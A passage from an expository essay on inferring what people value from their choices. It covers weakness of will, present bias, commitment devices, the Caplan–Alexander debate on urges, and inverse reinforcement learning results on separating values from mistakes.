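The usual remedy, which Savage credited to Allais, is to pay for one answer drawn at random. Only one toss can then count, so she can't spread her risk over ten. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy proved in *Incentives in Experiments* (2018) that this is essentially the only method that always makes honest answers best, if we assume only that replacing one of a person's possible prizes with something she likes better never makes the whole arrangement worse for her. Paying for every answer can also work if the things she likes best separately are also the ones she would like best together.

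*Separated Decisions* found that paying people based on one randomly chosen answer sometimes failed when they saw all the choices in a list, but worked when they saw each choice separately.

The remedy doesn't work for Omar because he breaks the assumption behind it. Each time he changes an answer from the city to hiking, he replaces a prize he values at $200 with one he values at $100. Yet six such changes raise the value of the whole arrangement from $200 to $260, because the random draw then gives him the mixture he wants. Even if a researcher asked him only once, he could toss a coin in private before answering.

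## Acting against one's own stated values

Ruth smokes every day and regrets it. Suppose she judges, even as she lights a cigarette, that it would be better not to. If she smokes it freely and intentionally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* would count this as weakness of will. Plato's Socrates denied that anyone could act this way. An observer has to decide whether Socrates was right, because the answer affects what Ruth's smoking shows about her preferences.

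### Davidson's puzzle

The philosopher Donald Davidson expressed the difficulty in three claims, which *A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will* sets out. In slightly simpler words, they are:

1. If a person wants to do x more than she wants to do y, and believes she is free to do either, then she will do x if she does either of them intentionally.
2. If she judges that it would be better to do x than y, then she wants to do x more than y.
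3. People sometimes intentionally do what they judge to be worse, while believing they are free to do what they judge to be better.

Each claim is plausible, but together they seem inconsistent. If Ruth judges that it would be better not to smoke, the second claim implies that she wants to abstain more than she wants to smoke. The first then implies that she won't smoke intentionally if she believes she is free to abstain. But Ruth and millions of other people make this judgment, believe they are free to abstain, and still smoke intentionally.

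Socrates would reject the third claim. On his view, Ruth must temporarily change her mind whenever she smokes. Her behaviour accurately shows what she thinks best at that moment, and her stated values describe what she thinks the rest of the time. Other philosophers, according to the encyclopedia entry *Weakness of the Will*, accept that people act against their judgement but say that such actions are never free. If they are right, Ruth's smoking is like compulsive hand-washing, and an observer shouldn't treat it as a choice. But that is hard to believe, because Ruth puts her cigarette out whenever her father-in-law arrives, which suggests she can control her smoking.

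*Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) recommends rejecting the second claim. ("Akrasia" is Greek for weakness of will.) It argues that Plato accepted this claim because he thought people were mostly self-interested, and that the philosopher R. M. Hare accepted it because he thought value judgements imply desires. If that claim is false, Ruth can judge that it would be better not to smoke and still want the cigarette more. This seems the simplest solution. The first claim is plausible if "wanting more" means feeling a stronger pull, and the second if it means thinking something more worthwhile.

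Davidson kept all three claims by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. Ruth judges that, given all her reasons, it would be better not to smoke. *Davidson on Actions*, a thesis, explains that this doesn't logically commit her to the unconditional judgement that it would be better not to smoke. Similarly, someone can accept that all the evidence points to rain without concluding that it will rain. The second claim is only about unconditional judgements, and Ruth's unconditional judgement is that smoking would be better. Her mistake is failing to draw the conclusion her reasons support. The 1980 paper objects that this only rephrases the problem. Davidson's account also implies that no one could draw the right conclusion and smoke anyway.

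Richard Holton proposed defining weakness of will as giving up a resolution too easily, whether or not the person acts against their own judgement. Stroud and Svirsky (2019), in *Notes to Weakness of Will*, report that other writers questioned whether ordinary people use the term this way, and that Holton also became less sure. But his definition is easier for an observer to apply, because a broken resolution is easier to see than a judgement made at the moment of acting.

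### Present bias

Economists have a simple model of people who make plans and then break them. A person with present bias gives extra weight to whatever happens now. In the usual version, she multiplies all future rewards by the same number, β, which is less than 1:

value now = u(today) + β × (u(tomorrow) + u(the day after) + …)

Suppose β is 0.5, and a woman can have 10 units of utility on Friday or 15 on Saturday. Her choice depends on when we ask her:

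| When she chooses | 10 on Friday | 15 on Saturday | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Friday | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |

On Thursday both rewards are in the future, so she halves the value of each and prefers the larger one. On Friday the smaller reward is immediate, so she halves only the value of the larger one and now prefers the smaller one. Her preference has changed even though she has learned nothing new and the rewards are the same.

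An observer who sees only Friday's choice might assume that she has no present bias. In the standard model without that bias, each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same number, δ. If she takes 10 units today over 15 tomorrow, then 15δ must be less than 10, so δ is below two-thirds. A million units 30 days from now would then be worth less than 6 to her today. The observer would conclude that she prefers 10 units now to the million, but she actually values the million at 500,000.

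Ruth may care a great deal about the state of her lungs in thirty years, but give half weight to everything that isn't happening now. The same observer would conclude that she hardly cares about the future state of her lungs.

Seeing Thursday's choice as well would help. If δ alone determined the choices, choosing 15 on Thursday would mean that δ is above two-thirds. That contradicts Friday's choice, so no constant rate of impatience fits both. An observer who still won't consider present bias has to treat one of the choices as a mistake.

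People with the same β can behave differently if they predict their own future choices differently. Economists call a person naive if she expects to stick to her plan, and sophisticated if she foresees that she won't. A sophisticated person would give up as much as 2.5 units of value on Thursday to make Friday's reward unavailable, while a naive person would give up nothing because she thinks she will wait for Saturday. So someone who doesn't try to restrict her future choices may still have a strong present bias.

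### Inferring values and biases together

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) developed a method for software that learns what people value from choices like these. Most such software assumes that people choose what is best for them, apart from random errors. The researchers point out that this assumption can lead to good predictions but wrong conclusions about values, and give the example of a smoker much like Ruth.

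In the main example, a simulated person named Alice is looking for lunch. She takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and eats there instead. Another branch of the same donut chain was closer to where she started, so if she had wanted a donut all along, she would probably have gone to that one. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she avoids the donut shop by taking a longer route to the café.

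Suppose Alice follows the β model with β at 0.5, the donut is worth 10 as she eats it, and the meal at the café is worth V. (Evans and colleagues instead used hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows.) When she sets out, both are in the future, so she heads for the café only if 0.5V is more than 5, which means V is above 10. At the door of the donut shop, the donut is immediate, so she stops only if 0.5V is less than 10, which means V is below 20. Because she set out for the café but stopped for the donut, we can infer that V is between 10 and 20. If she had reached the café, we would have only a lower bound.

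In real cases an observer doesn't know β, or whether the person is naive, or what she believes about the restaurants. Evans and colleagues infer all of these together:

1. They list possible people. Each is a combination of tastes, beliefs about which restaurants are open, a strength of discounting, a level of choice precision, and a type (naive, sophisticated or unbiased).
2. For each possible person, they calculate the probability that she would take the observed path.
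3. They multiply this by how likely that combination seemed beforehand, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. To find the probability that she prefers the café, they add up the probabilities of all the combinations in which she does.

The method infers from Alice's path that she is either naive or very careless. If Beth's path passes a noodle shop that has closed, she may instead have been heading there and settled for the café when she found it shut. Her path is evidence that she likes noodles only if she believed the shop was open, so the observer can't infer her tastes without considering her beliefs.

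In another example, the same person eats donuts twice and goes to the café once, by the long route. A method that ignores temptation infers that she prefers donuts and treats the café visit as an error. The method of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. This probability is higher if the observer thinks beforehand that she is unlikely to be very careless.

The researchers compared these inferences with those of ordinary people. In the first experiment, 120 participants saw the walker go to the café twice before they rated a set of explanations for each path. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's path and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In the second experiment, 71 participants who knew nothing about the walker's tastes or beliefs wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than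 temptation, and the method also ranked those explanations higher. Temptation explains Alice's path only if the café's value lies in a narrow range, such as 10 to 20, so it is less likely without other evidence.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three meals, and 54 per cent concluded that the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with the method's figure of 0.59. The result does show that many people don't just count visits, but it is too close to an even split to show much more. Because the walker was simulated, agreement between the method and human judges doesn't show that either could find out what a real person values. The method can also recover only the biases that somebody has thought to include, and choices alone can't determine which ones to include.

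### Restricting one's own future choices

If people foresee that they will act against their plans, some of them will probably take steps to prevent it. Such steps would be better evidence of inner conflict than regret, because people have to give something up to take them.

Gym membership looks like an example. A flat monthly fee makes each visit free, which might encourage a member to go. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier studied the records of 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members who paid more than $70 a month went about 4.3 times a month, so each visit cost them over $17. A ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit, and 80 per cent of monthly members would have saved money by paying per visit.

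Some members may have accepted the higher price to make themselves exercise, but DellaVigna and Malmendier think most were overconfident. Members they surveyed expected to go 9.5 times a month, while actual attendance averaged 4.17. Members also waited an average of more than two months between their last visit and the end of their membership, which does nothing to encourage exercise. The choice of contract shows how often members expected or hoped to go, so an economist who saw only the contracts and assumed that people predict their own behaviour correctly would have wrongly concluded that they went at least twice a week.

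A locked savings account is a clearer case because the lock is its only attraction. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered 710 customers an account they couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, but 202 of them (28.4 per cent) opened one. After a year, average savings among everyone offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in a group that received no offer, though the difference was only about $8.

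Before making the offer, the researchers had asked customers to choose between imaginary payments at different times. Some were impatient when one payment was immediate but patient when both were in the future. Present bias, uncertainty about the future or careless answers could all produce this pattern, but only present bias or something similar would make people want a locked account. Women who showed the pattern were more likely to open one. The result for men was similar but not statistically significant.

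People who restrict their own future choices don't always pick a restriction that works. In another Philippine experiment, *When Commitment Fails*, customers set their own penalty for missing a savings instalment, and 55 per cent of them defaulted. The defaulters seem to have known they had a self-control problem but underestimated it, so they set penalties that were too small.

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, some of whom could set daily time limits on phone apps such as Instagram and YouTube. A new limit took effect the next day, and the phone then blocked the app once the person reached the limit. The limits were optional, but 89 per cent of this group used them. The group's social media use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, people would pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another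 three weeks.

The researchers also paid a randomly chosen group to use social media less. Six weeks after the payments stopped, this group still used it 12 minutes a day less than the others, which suggests that using it is partly a habit. From both results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would use social media 31 per cent less, or 48 minutes a day, if they had no problems with self-control. This is about twice the reduction from the limits, so the figure depends a good deal on their economic model. It is also an average: self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, and say the effects would probably have been smaller without this guidance.

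### Committing to exercise less

These studies assume that people who accept a restriction want to control themselves. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested this with 1,248 members of a gym. They offered each member a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if she went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. Someone with no self-control problem has no reason to take the second offer, because it can't pay more than the first. Yet 49 per cent took it, and 64 per cent did when the target was 8 visits.

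The researchers then offered the opposite contract, which paid $80 only if the member went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted, though hardly anyone who joins a gym needs help to go less often. About half of the people who committed to going more often also committed to going less often, which makes no sense as a way of controlling oneself. Carrera and colleagues checked whether people had confused the two contracts or weren't paying attention, and found that neither explained the results. They think many people find such offers hard to value, or tend to accept unfamiliar ones.

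The researchers also told some members how much people at that gym overestimate their attendance. If people take these contracts because they understand their own weakness, this information should have made the contracts more popular, but it made them less popular.

Carrera and colleagues still find evidence of present bias. They estimate an average β of 0.55, while people behaved as if they thought theirs was 0.84. They also measured how much people wanted to change without relying on whether they accepted a contract. Suppose a member expects to go to the gym 8 times. Raising her reward by $1 per visit should be worth about $8 to her. If she would pay $10 for the increase, the extra $2 shows that she values its effect on her own behaviour. By this measure, members valued each additional visit at $1.78 on average. They did want to exercise more, but whether a member accepted a contract was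 a poor guide to how much.

This makes a single restriction weaker evidence of a conflict between plans and actions. The savings study is still fairly good evidence, since the locked accounts were more popular with the women whose answers suggested present bias. Nobody offered the phone users a tool for making themselves scroll more, so we don't know how many would have accepted it. But the effect of the limits lasted 12 weeks, which novelty alone wouldn't easily explain.

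### Would a threat change it?

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that there is much less conflict here than people claim. In 2006, drawing on the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, Caplan (2006), in *The Economics of Szasz*, argued that most mental illnesses, including alcoholism, are unusual preferences. The part that concerns acting against one's values goes roughly like this:

1. If a person doesn't do something, either she can't, which is a constraint, or she doesn't want to enough, which is a preference.
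2. If a change in incentives alone would make her do it, she was able to do it all along.
3. Heavy drinkers would stop if someone pointed a gun at them. Many heavy users of drugs and alcohol stop for much less, such as a moderate payment.
4. So they are able to stop, and their drinking shows a preference for alcohol over the things it costs them.

Caplan calls the second step the "Gun-to-the-Head Test". A paralysed man can't walk even at gunpoint, so his paralysis is a constraint. Caplan isn't impressed by drinkers' regret, because saying one wants to change is a good way to avoid blame and punishment. In a later reply, *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, he compares such statements to telling a host "I can't come to your party". The guest means she doesn't want to come, and she isn't exactly lying, just avoiding an ugly truth.

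Caplan accepts that some regret is sincere. In *The Depression Preference*, a post on Econlib, he says that many alcoholics would press a button that removed their craving. He calls this a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have, similar to Frankfurt's second-order desires. But given the cravings they have, they prefer to drink. Caplan points out that almost everyone would like to be less lazy or more patient, and nobody treats that wish as a reason to ignore people's behavior.

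The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has replied several times. His main reply, *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020), argues that Caplan's test would classify many physical illnesses as preferences. At gunpoint, someone with an unbearable itch could keep still, and someone with a migraine could go to a noisy party. By Caplan's reasoning, the first person prefers scratching and the second prefers dark rooms.

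Alexander distinguishes goals, which are preferences a person endorses, from urges, which she would rather not have. Each has a strength, and she acts on the strongest. In one example, a woman has looked forward to her child's wedding for years, with a strength of 100. A migraine gives her an urge of strength 200 to stay in her room, so she misses the wedding and is miserable. If someone had threatened to shoot her unless she went, she would have gone, because her fear of death has a strength of 9,999. The threat would have given her a stronger motive to go, but that doesn't show that without it she wanted to stay in her room in any sense that should matter to her family.

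Small incentives can work in the same way. Alexander imagines a drinker whose urge has a strength of 180 and whose wish to stay sober and look after his family has a strength of 150. The drinker reads a book about self-control and gives a company $20,000 that it will return only if he stays sober for a year. Each adds 20 in favour of sobriety, so he now stays sober, by 190 to 180. If his friend dies and he stops going to meetings, he drinks again. He has wanted to be sober throughout, though an observer who went only by his behaviour would think his values had changed twice.

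Alexander also denies that there is a sharp line between preferences and constraints. *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness* (2023) describes a hypothetical runner who normally stops after 5 kilometres but, under increasingly severe threats, runs 7.1 before collapsing. It would be odd to say that he merely preferred not to run 7.1 kilometres but was unable to run 7.2, since the same exhaustion made both difficult.

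In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, Alexander uses an example to argue that a drinker's regret can be sincere. A man goes to Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years, gets drunk once, and is so ashamed that he attempts suicide. Nobody would go to such lengths just to excuse one night of drinking.

Caplan's test shows less than he thinks. A threat is a very large offer, so we can treat it like the offers for Nadia's ticket. If Ruth puts out her cigarette at gunpoint, we learn that she values the cigarette less than her life, which is a loose upper bound on its value to her. Her response shows that her smoking isn't like paralysis, but it doesn't show whether she endorses smoking.

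Nobody has measured the strengths Alexander describes, and if we infer them from what a person did, "the strongest wins" can explain any behaviour. Samuelson made the same complaint about utility. The distinction between goals and urges is easier to test, because we can check whether a person takes steps against an urge when she isn't feeling it.

### The planning self and the acting self

Suppose Ruth plans on Sunday not to smoke on Monday, but then smokes. We can call the Ruth who makes the plan her planning self and the Ruth who breaks it her acting self. To decide whether the gym contracts did any good, Carrera and colleagues had to choose which self's preferences to count. They judged the results by what people wanted in the long run, without present bias, and by that standard the average person who took the 12-visit contract lost $18.69. Much of economics uses the same standard, but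 it needs to be justified.

The best case for the planning self is that the person shares its view for nearly all of her life. In the example with β = 0.5, the woman prefers 15 on Saturday to 10 on Friday whenever we ask her before Friday. She disagrees only on Friday, and even then she would advise herself to be patient next week. Her acting self makes an exception for the present but, as with Ruth's hundred cravings, she would never choose a whole life of such exceptions. The planning self also gives something up to defend its view when it locks away its savings or blocks its own phone.

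The best case for the acting self is that it has to do the work and knows more about what the work involves. Someone who decides on Sunday evening to run at six on Monday morning doesn't yet know how badly she will sleep or how cold it will be. People can also badly misjudge their own behavior when they plan, as the gym members did when they expected to make more than twice as many visits as they made. And a plan can express what other people approve of. Caplan suggests that in 1960 most gay people would have pressed a button to become straight. They would have been responding to the intolerance around them, and it would be perverse to call their attraction a mere urge that interfered with their true values. Alexander acknowledges that cases like this are awkward for his view.

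Caplan also argues that if divided selves were important, stickK, a website where people can commit themselves to their goals, would be a giant company. That it isn't one is weak evidence, because people don't seek protection against a temptation they expect to resist, and Carrera and colleagues found that most people underestimate their present bias.

Arnold Kling raises a harder case in *Scott Alexander on human decision-making*. A man with a hangover resolves never to get drunk again, but at the next party he would rather have another drink. Kling sees no simple answer to whether we should side with the resolution or the desire to drink. Like Ruth's regret just after a cigarette, the man's resolution comes when he feels only the bad effects, while at the party he feels only the pleasure. It would be better to ask him on an ordinary afternoon, when he is neither drinking nor hungover.

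A plan also deserves more weight if the person has lived under it, knows what she gives up by following it, and chooses it again in private. Carrera and colleagues mention a study of data-entry workers in which those with inconsistent plans were more likely to choose restrictive contracts, but only after they had tried such contracts repeatedly.

If Ruth still thinks she shouldn't smoke while she is craving a cigarette, her desire to smoke is stronger but she hasn't changed her mind, and the observer should side with her plan. If her judgement changes with the craving, the observer could offer to lock her cigarettes away for a month, then ask whether she wants another month like it.

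## Separating values from mistakes

An observer who calls Ruth's cigarette a mistake is claiming that she values her health more than smoking, and that something in how she makes decisions keeps her from acting on that preference. Another observer could say that she values smoking more and makes decisions perfectly well, and both accounts would fit everything she does.

This problem takes a precise form in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the software tries to infer the reward function from a person's actions. Google, for example, has inferred travellers' route preferences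 from 110 million trips. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), this improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function, R, describes what she values. The planner, p, is everything that turns those values into behaviour, including her skills, biases and mistakes. (It has nothing to do with Ruth's planning self.) Together they produce a policy, π, which is a complete list of what she would do in every situation:

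p(R) = π

The observer can see the policy but neither of the parts.

Marta, a fifth invented person, lives inland and has refused every offer of a home on the coast. Here are four explanations, with made-up values:

| Explanation | How she chooses | Value of home | Value of the coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational and loves home | Takes the option she values more | 1 | 0 |
| She runs on habit and wants nothing | Stays, whatever she values | 0 | 0 |
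| She is perverse and hates home | Takes the option she values less | −1 | 0 |
| She wants the sea but is slow to act | Moves only if she would gain more than 3 | 0 | 2 |

All four explanations predict that Marta stays. But a friend who wants to help her should leave her alone if she loves home, and help her move if she is perverse or slow to act. If she has no preferences, it doesn't matter what the friend does.

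More evidence helps less than we might hope. Suppose Marta accepts a coastal home that comes with a large pay rise. She doesn't always stay, then, but she could be refusing small offers and accepting large ones out of habit, without wanting anything. The perverse explanation, that she chooses what she hates, also still fits if she hates money even more than she hates her home.

### Any values fit any behaviour

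Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function R is compatible with any policy π under some planner. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores R and always produces π. If π is Marta's policy, this planner matches her behavior whatever her values are, so watching her can't rule out any values.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what a person would do in every situation, so the problem isn't a shortage of data. Researchers already knew of two milder problems. The first is that the scale of the rewards is arbitrary, which is harmless because it doesn't affect how she ranks outcomes. The second is that several rankings may explain what she does in one environment, even if she always chooses what is best for her. An observer can narrow these down by watching her in other environments, but that may not help if her planner, the process that turns her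 preferences into choices, is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

They also ask how badly things could go if software acted for someone whose values it didn't know. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved a result that applies here. Whatever the software does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose. The reason is easy to see if we compare a reward function R with its negative, −R:

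1. Let "best" and "worst" be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could collect under R. A policy that collects v loses best − v.
2. Under −R, every total changes sign. The best possible total is now −worst, and the same policy collects −v, so it loses v − worst.
3. The two losses add up to best − worst, so at least one of them is half of that or more.
4. This holds for every R, including the one with the biggest gap between best and worst.

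Suppose software has to choose which of two places Marta will live in, and each is worth between −1 and 1 to her. Whichever place it picks, she could end up 2 worse off than in the other. Tossing a coin lowers her worst-case average loss to 1, and no method can guarantee a smaller loss.

This isn't surprising, since the argument includes no assumption that perverse people are less likely than sensible ones. Many similar results in computer science stop mattering once we assume that simpler explanations are more probable.

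### Short programs

We could count the parts of an explanation, as we did for Ana's two refusals, but Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. This measure, called Kolmogorov complexity, is the most general version of Occam's razor they know of. They show that it doesn't reliably exclude three explanations that nobody would accept, which they call degenerate:

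- The person values nothing, and her planner simply produces π.
- She values only doing whatever π prescribes, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She hates doing whatever π prescribes, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Some invented lengths show how the proof works. Suppose the shortest program for Marta's policy is 1,000 bits long, and applying a planner to a reward function takes 10 bits. Any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour must then take at least 990 bits together, because otherwise adding the 10 bits would give a program for her policy shorter than 1,000 bits. A degenerate pair can consist of the 1,000-bit program plus, say, 20 bits to turn it into a planner or a reward function. This pair takes 1,020 bits, at most 30 more than the simplest pair.

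The second result is that an explanation with reversed values can fit the same behavior and be about as simple. For any planner p, there is a planner −p that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. If p and R produce Marta's policy, then −p and −R do too, because the two minus signs cancel. Describing −p and −R takes almost no more code than describing p and R. An explanation in which Marta wants the sea but is slow to act is therefore about as simple as one in which she hates the sea and is slow to act against her own preferences.

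Both proofs require a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express operations such as reversing a sign in a few symbols. Someone could design a language that expresses the true explanation of Marta's choices in a single character, but they would need to know that explanation first.

Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the explanation most of us would accept is much longer than the degenerate ones. They call this a conjecture and support it informally:

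1. An acceptable explanation has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The planner has to get such differences right.
2. People disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently in one study, and people have disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's puzzle. An explanation that takes a side seems to contain information that the policy doesn't.
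3. Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to values for a very long time, and nobody has found one.

Simplicity still doesn't separate values from mistakes if we count a program's running time as well as its length. The planner that ignores values runs about as fast as the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the other degenerate pairs can be nearly as fast. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would still allow an explanation that is no more believable, such as that Marta acts out of habit on weekdays and at weekends values nothing except following her policy.

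The proved part is weaker than it may sound. In the usual version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of 30 bits is a factor of about a billion. If the acceptable explanation of Marta took 990 bits and a degenerate one took 1,020, simplicity would overwhelmingly favour the acceptable one. If the acceptable one took 1,300 bits, simplicity would rule it out. The case against simplicity therefore depends heavily on the conjecture, except for the reversed pair, which may be no longer than the acceptable explanation.

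### The comparison with physics

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, replied that the argument would count against physics too. A physicist explains events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as we explain a policy by combining a planner with a reward function. Physics also has degenerate explanations. The universe might have started empty, under a law that lists everything that will ever happen. Or the initial conditions might contain the whole of history, and the laws might do nothing. Either explanation is only a few bits longer than the shortest program for the history of the world, yet physicists still trust Occam's razor.

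Kokotajlo also pointed out that the informal arguments don't support the conjecture. They suggest that the acceptable explanation is complicated, but Marta's behaviour is complicated too. Perhaps the shortest program for her policy works by applying her real planner to her real values. The degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer than the real one, because they would have to contain it. Kokotajlo didn't believe this hypothesis, but thought Armstrong and Mindermann had given little evidence against it.

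Armstrong answered that physicists want to predict events, including the results of experiments nobody has run, and that the corresponding task for Marta is to predict her policy. Splitting the policy into values and mistakes is a further step. Unlimited data and computing power would leave a physicist with nothing to find out, but an observer who could predict everything Marta does still wouldn't know whether to help her move house.

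Armstrong also compared explanations to compressed files. Every explanation unpacks into Marta's policy, but the acceptable one also unpacks into a long record of which choices were mistakes and how bad they were. A file that contains more should be larger, unless there is a short method for deriving the record from the policy. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes the point in dispute, because if the shortest program for the policy already contains her real planner and values, the record of her mistakes adds no length.

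Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, agreed that simplicity alone might well fail to find laws that tell us what would have happened under other initial conditions. But Shah thought that the universe probably does run on simple laws that hold for any starting point, whereas Shah would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that drove everything they did. Shah also argued that many ways of splitting a policy are about equally simple, so it would be a coincidence if the right one were the simplest. Kokotajlo replied that most of these alternatives add a complication to a simpler explanation, which is what Occam's razor is meant to remove.

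Physicists see the same laws act in countless different situations, while we see Marta's planner act on only one set of values, hers. This seems the most useful difference between the two cases, because researchers can do something about it.

Kokotajlo is right that the conjecture is unproved. If brains contain a fairly simple planner and a separate store of values, we might be able to identify both by favoring simple explanations. Shah gives a good reason to doubt that brains are built this way, and Kokotajlo expects that a better theory of the mind would have many components and that people would argue about which ones count as values.

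The comparison with physics fails for reversed values. A physicist can also put two cancelling minus signs into a theory, but nobody has to choose between the two versions because they predict the same events. An observer who gets the sign of Marta's values wrong, however, will harm her. One version might still be simpler by a few bits, but that is little to rely on, and the other could be simpler in another reasonable description language.

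One objection is that Marta is a physical person, and a brain that competently seeks good outcomes must be simpler than one that incompetently seeks terrible ones. Armstrong replied that having preferences is an interpretation we place on people rather than a fact about them. We interpret people this way easily because we use our own minds as a model, but for software without such a mind, treating everyone as fully rational might be simpler. Whether Armstrong is right depends on what preferences are, which is disputed. If they are patterns of choice, there is nothing further to find, but if they are states of mind, as Hausman thinks, Marta's brain might settle what she prefers even though her policy doesn't.

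### The donor

Kokotajlo's best example is someone who says she cares about the poor but gives little, gives where people can see it, and chooses charities that achieve very little. One explanation is that she wants the poor to be better off but is forgetful, easily embarrassed and bad at judging charities. Another is that she wants her friends, and herself, to believe that she cares. Both fit her behaviour, but the second requires fewer assumptions. If we conclude that she doesn't really care, we seem to be using Occam's razor to infer her values.

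We can prefer the simpler account of the donor's values, but only if we first assume that her planner is reasonably good at getting her what she wants. Without that assumption, we would also have to consider that she wants the poor to suffer and is hopeless at bringing it about. The example therefore shows that simplicity helps us choose between values once we have fixed the planner within limits, which is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

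As in the sharing game, what the donor gives in secret would be better evidence than a count of excuses, though it can't show whether she gives in order to think well of herself.

### Small errors in the planner

Most research avoids these problems by assuming a planner. The assumed planner is usually perfectly rational or follows some version of the formula for noisy choices, though Evans and colleagues added particular biases. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that psychology can make such planners more accurate but never perfect. We therefore need to know whether the values inferred with a nearly correct planner are themselves nearly correct.

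In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far behaviour can depart from each of the standard planners before the inferred values go wrong. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) describe one consequence in *Supervised Reward Inference*. Even with unlimited data, software that assumes noisy choices can reliably identify the best actions only if people take their best action more often than any other. If quitting is best for Ruth, she doesn't meet this condition, because every day she chooses not to quit.

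The later results are more worrying. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 they rank all policies the same way, and at 0.5 they are almost unrelated. Suppose the software is slightly wrong about δ, the daily discount on future rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that, however small the error, the software can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

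In an invented example, Nadia can hand over $985 today and get $1,000 back tomorrow, but she has to visit a bank, which she dislikes enough to pay $2 to avoid. Her δ is 0.99, so tomorrow's $1,000 is worth $990 to her now, and she accepts because she comes out $3 ahead. Software that assumes a δ of 0.98 values the $1,000 at only $980, so the deal seems to lose her $5. Because she accepted, the software wrongly infers that she likes visiting the bank and values the visit at $5 or more. The error in δ was only 0.01, and with larger sums a much smaller error would have the same effect.

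The same result holds for small errors about what a person's actions lead to. Small errors about the behaviour itself can also be serious. If Marta's choices are noisy, picking the coast 50.1 per cent of the time means she slightly prefers it, while picking it 49.9 per cent of the time means she slightly prefers home. No realistic record of her choices could distinguish these two rates.

An error in choice precision, θ, does no harm within the noisy-choice model, because it only changes the scale of the inferred rewards.

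Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan studied actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to press a brake. According to a summary by Schwarzer and colleagues, their work showed that arbitrarily small errors in the planner can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the numbers that define the reward function. Skalse and Abate object to measuring the error this way because doubling every reward changes all the numbers but not the ranking, while two sets of very small rewards can be numerically close and rank everything in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate also mention work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues on software that is wrong about which options a person had, where the results were catastrophic in some cases.

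These results concern the worst case. Nadia's example depends on large sums nearly cancelling out, so that her feelings about the bank decide the outcome, and many everyday choices aren't like that. Skalse and Abate suggest that the guarantees might improve if software searched only a limited range of reward functions that included the true one. They leave open whether their result about δ extends to hyperbolic discounting, which Evans and colleagues used to model their donut eaters. So we can't assume that a nearly correct planner is good enough, but we don't know how often it fails in practice.

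### Learning from people whose goals we know

We only see Marta's planner applied to her own values. Researchers can get around this by studying people whose goals they already know. For example, Cason and Plott's card was worth $2, so asking $3 for it was recognizable as a mistake without a theory of people's values.

Schwarzer and colleagues build a method on this idea. They collect examples of behaviour, each paired with the reward function behind it, and train software to predict the reward directly from the behaviour, without having to describe the planner. The software can learn from clumsy attempts, or even from gestures that show what a person wants without achieving it. The researchers prove that with enough data, and under standard assumptions, no other method could do better on average from the same behaviour. On an existing test with flawed behaviour, the method came close to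 the highest possible score. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when the demonstrations were arbitrarily bad.

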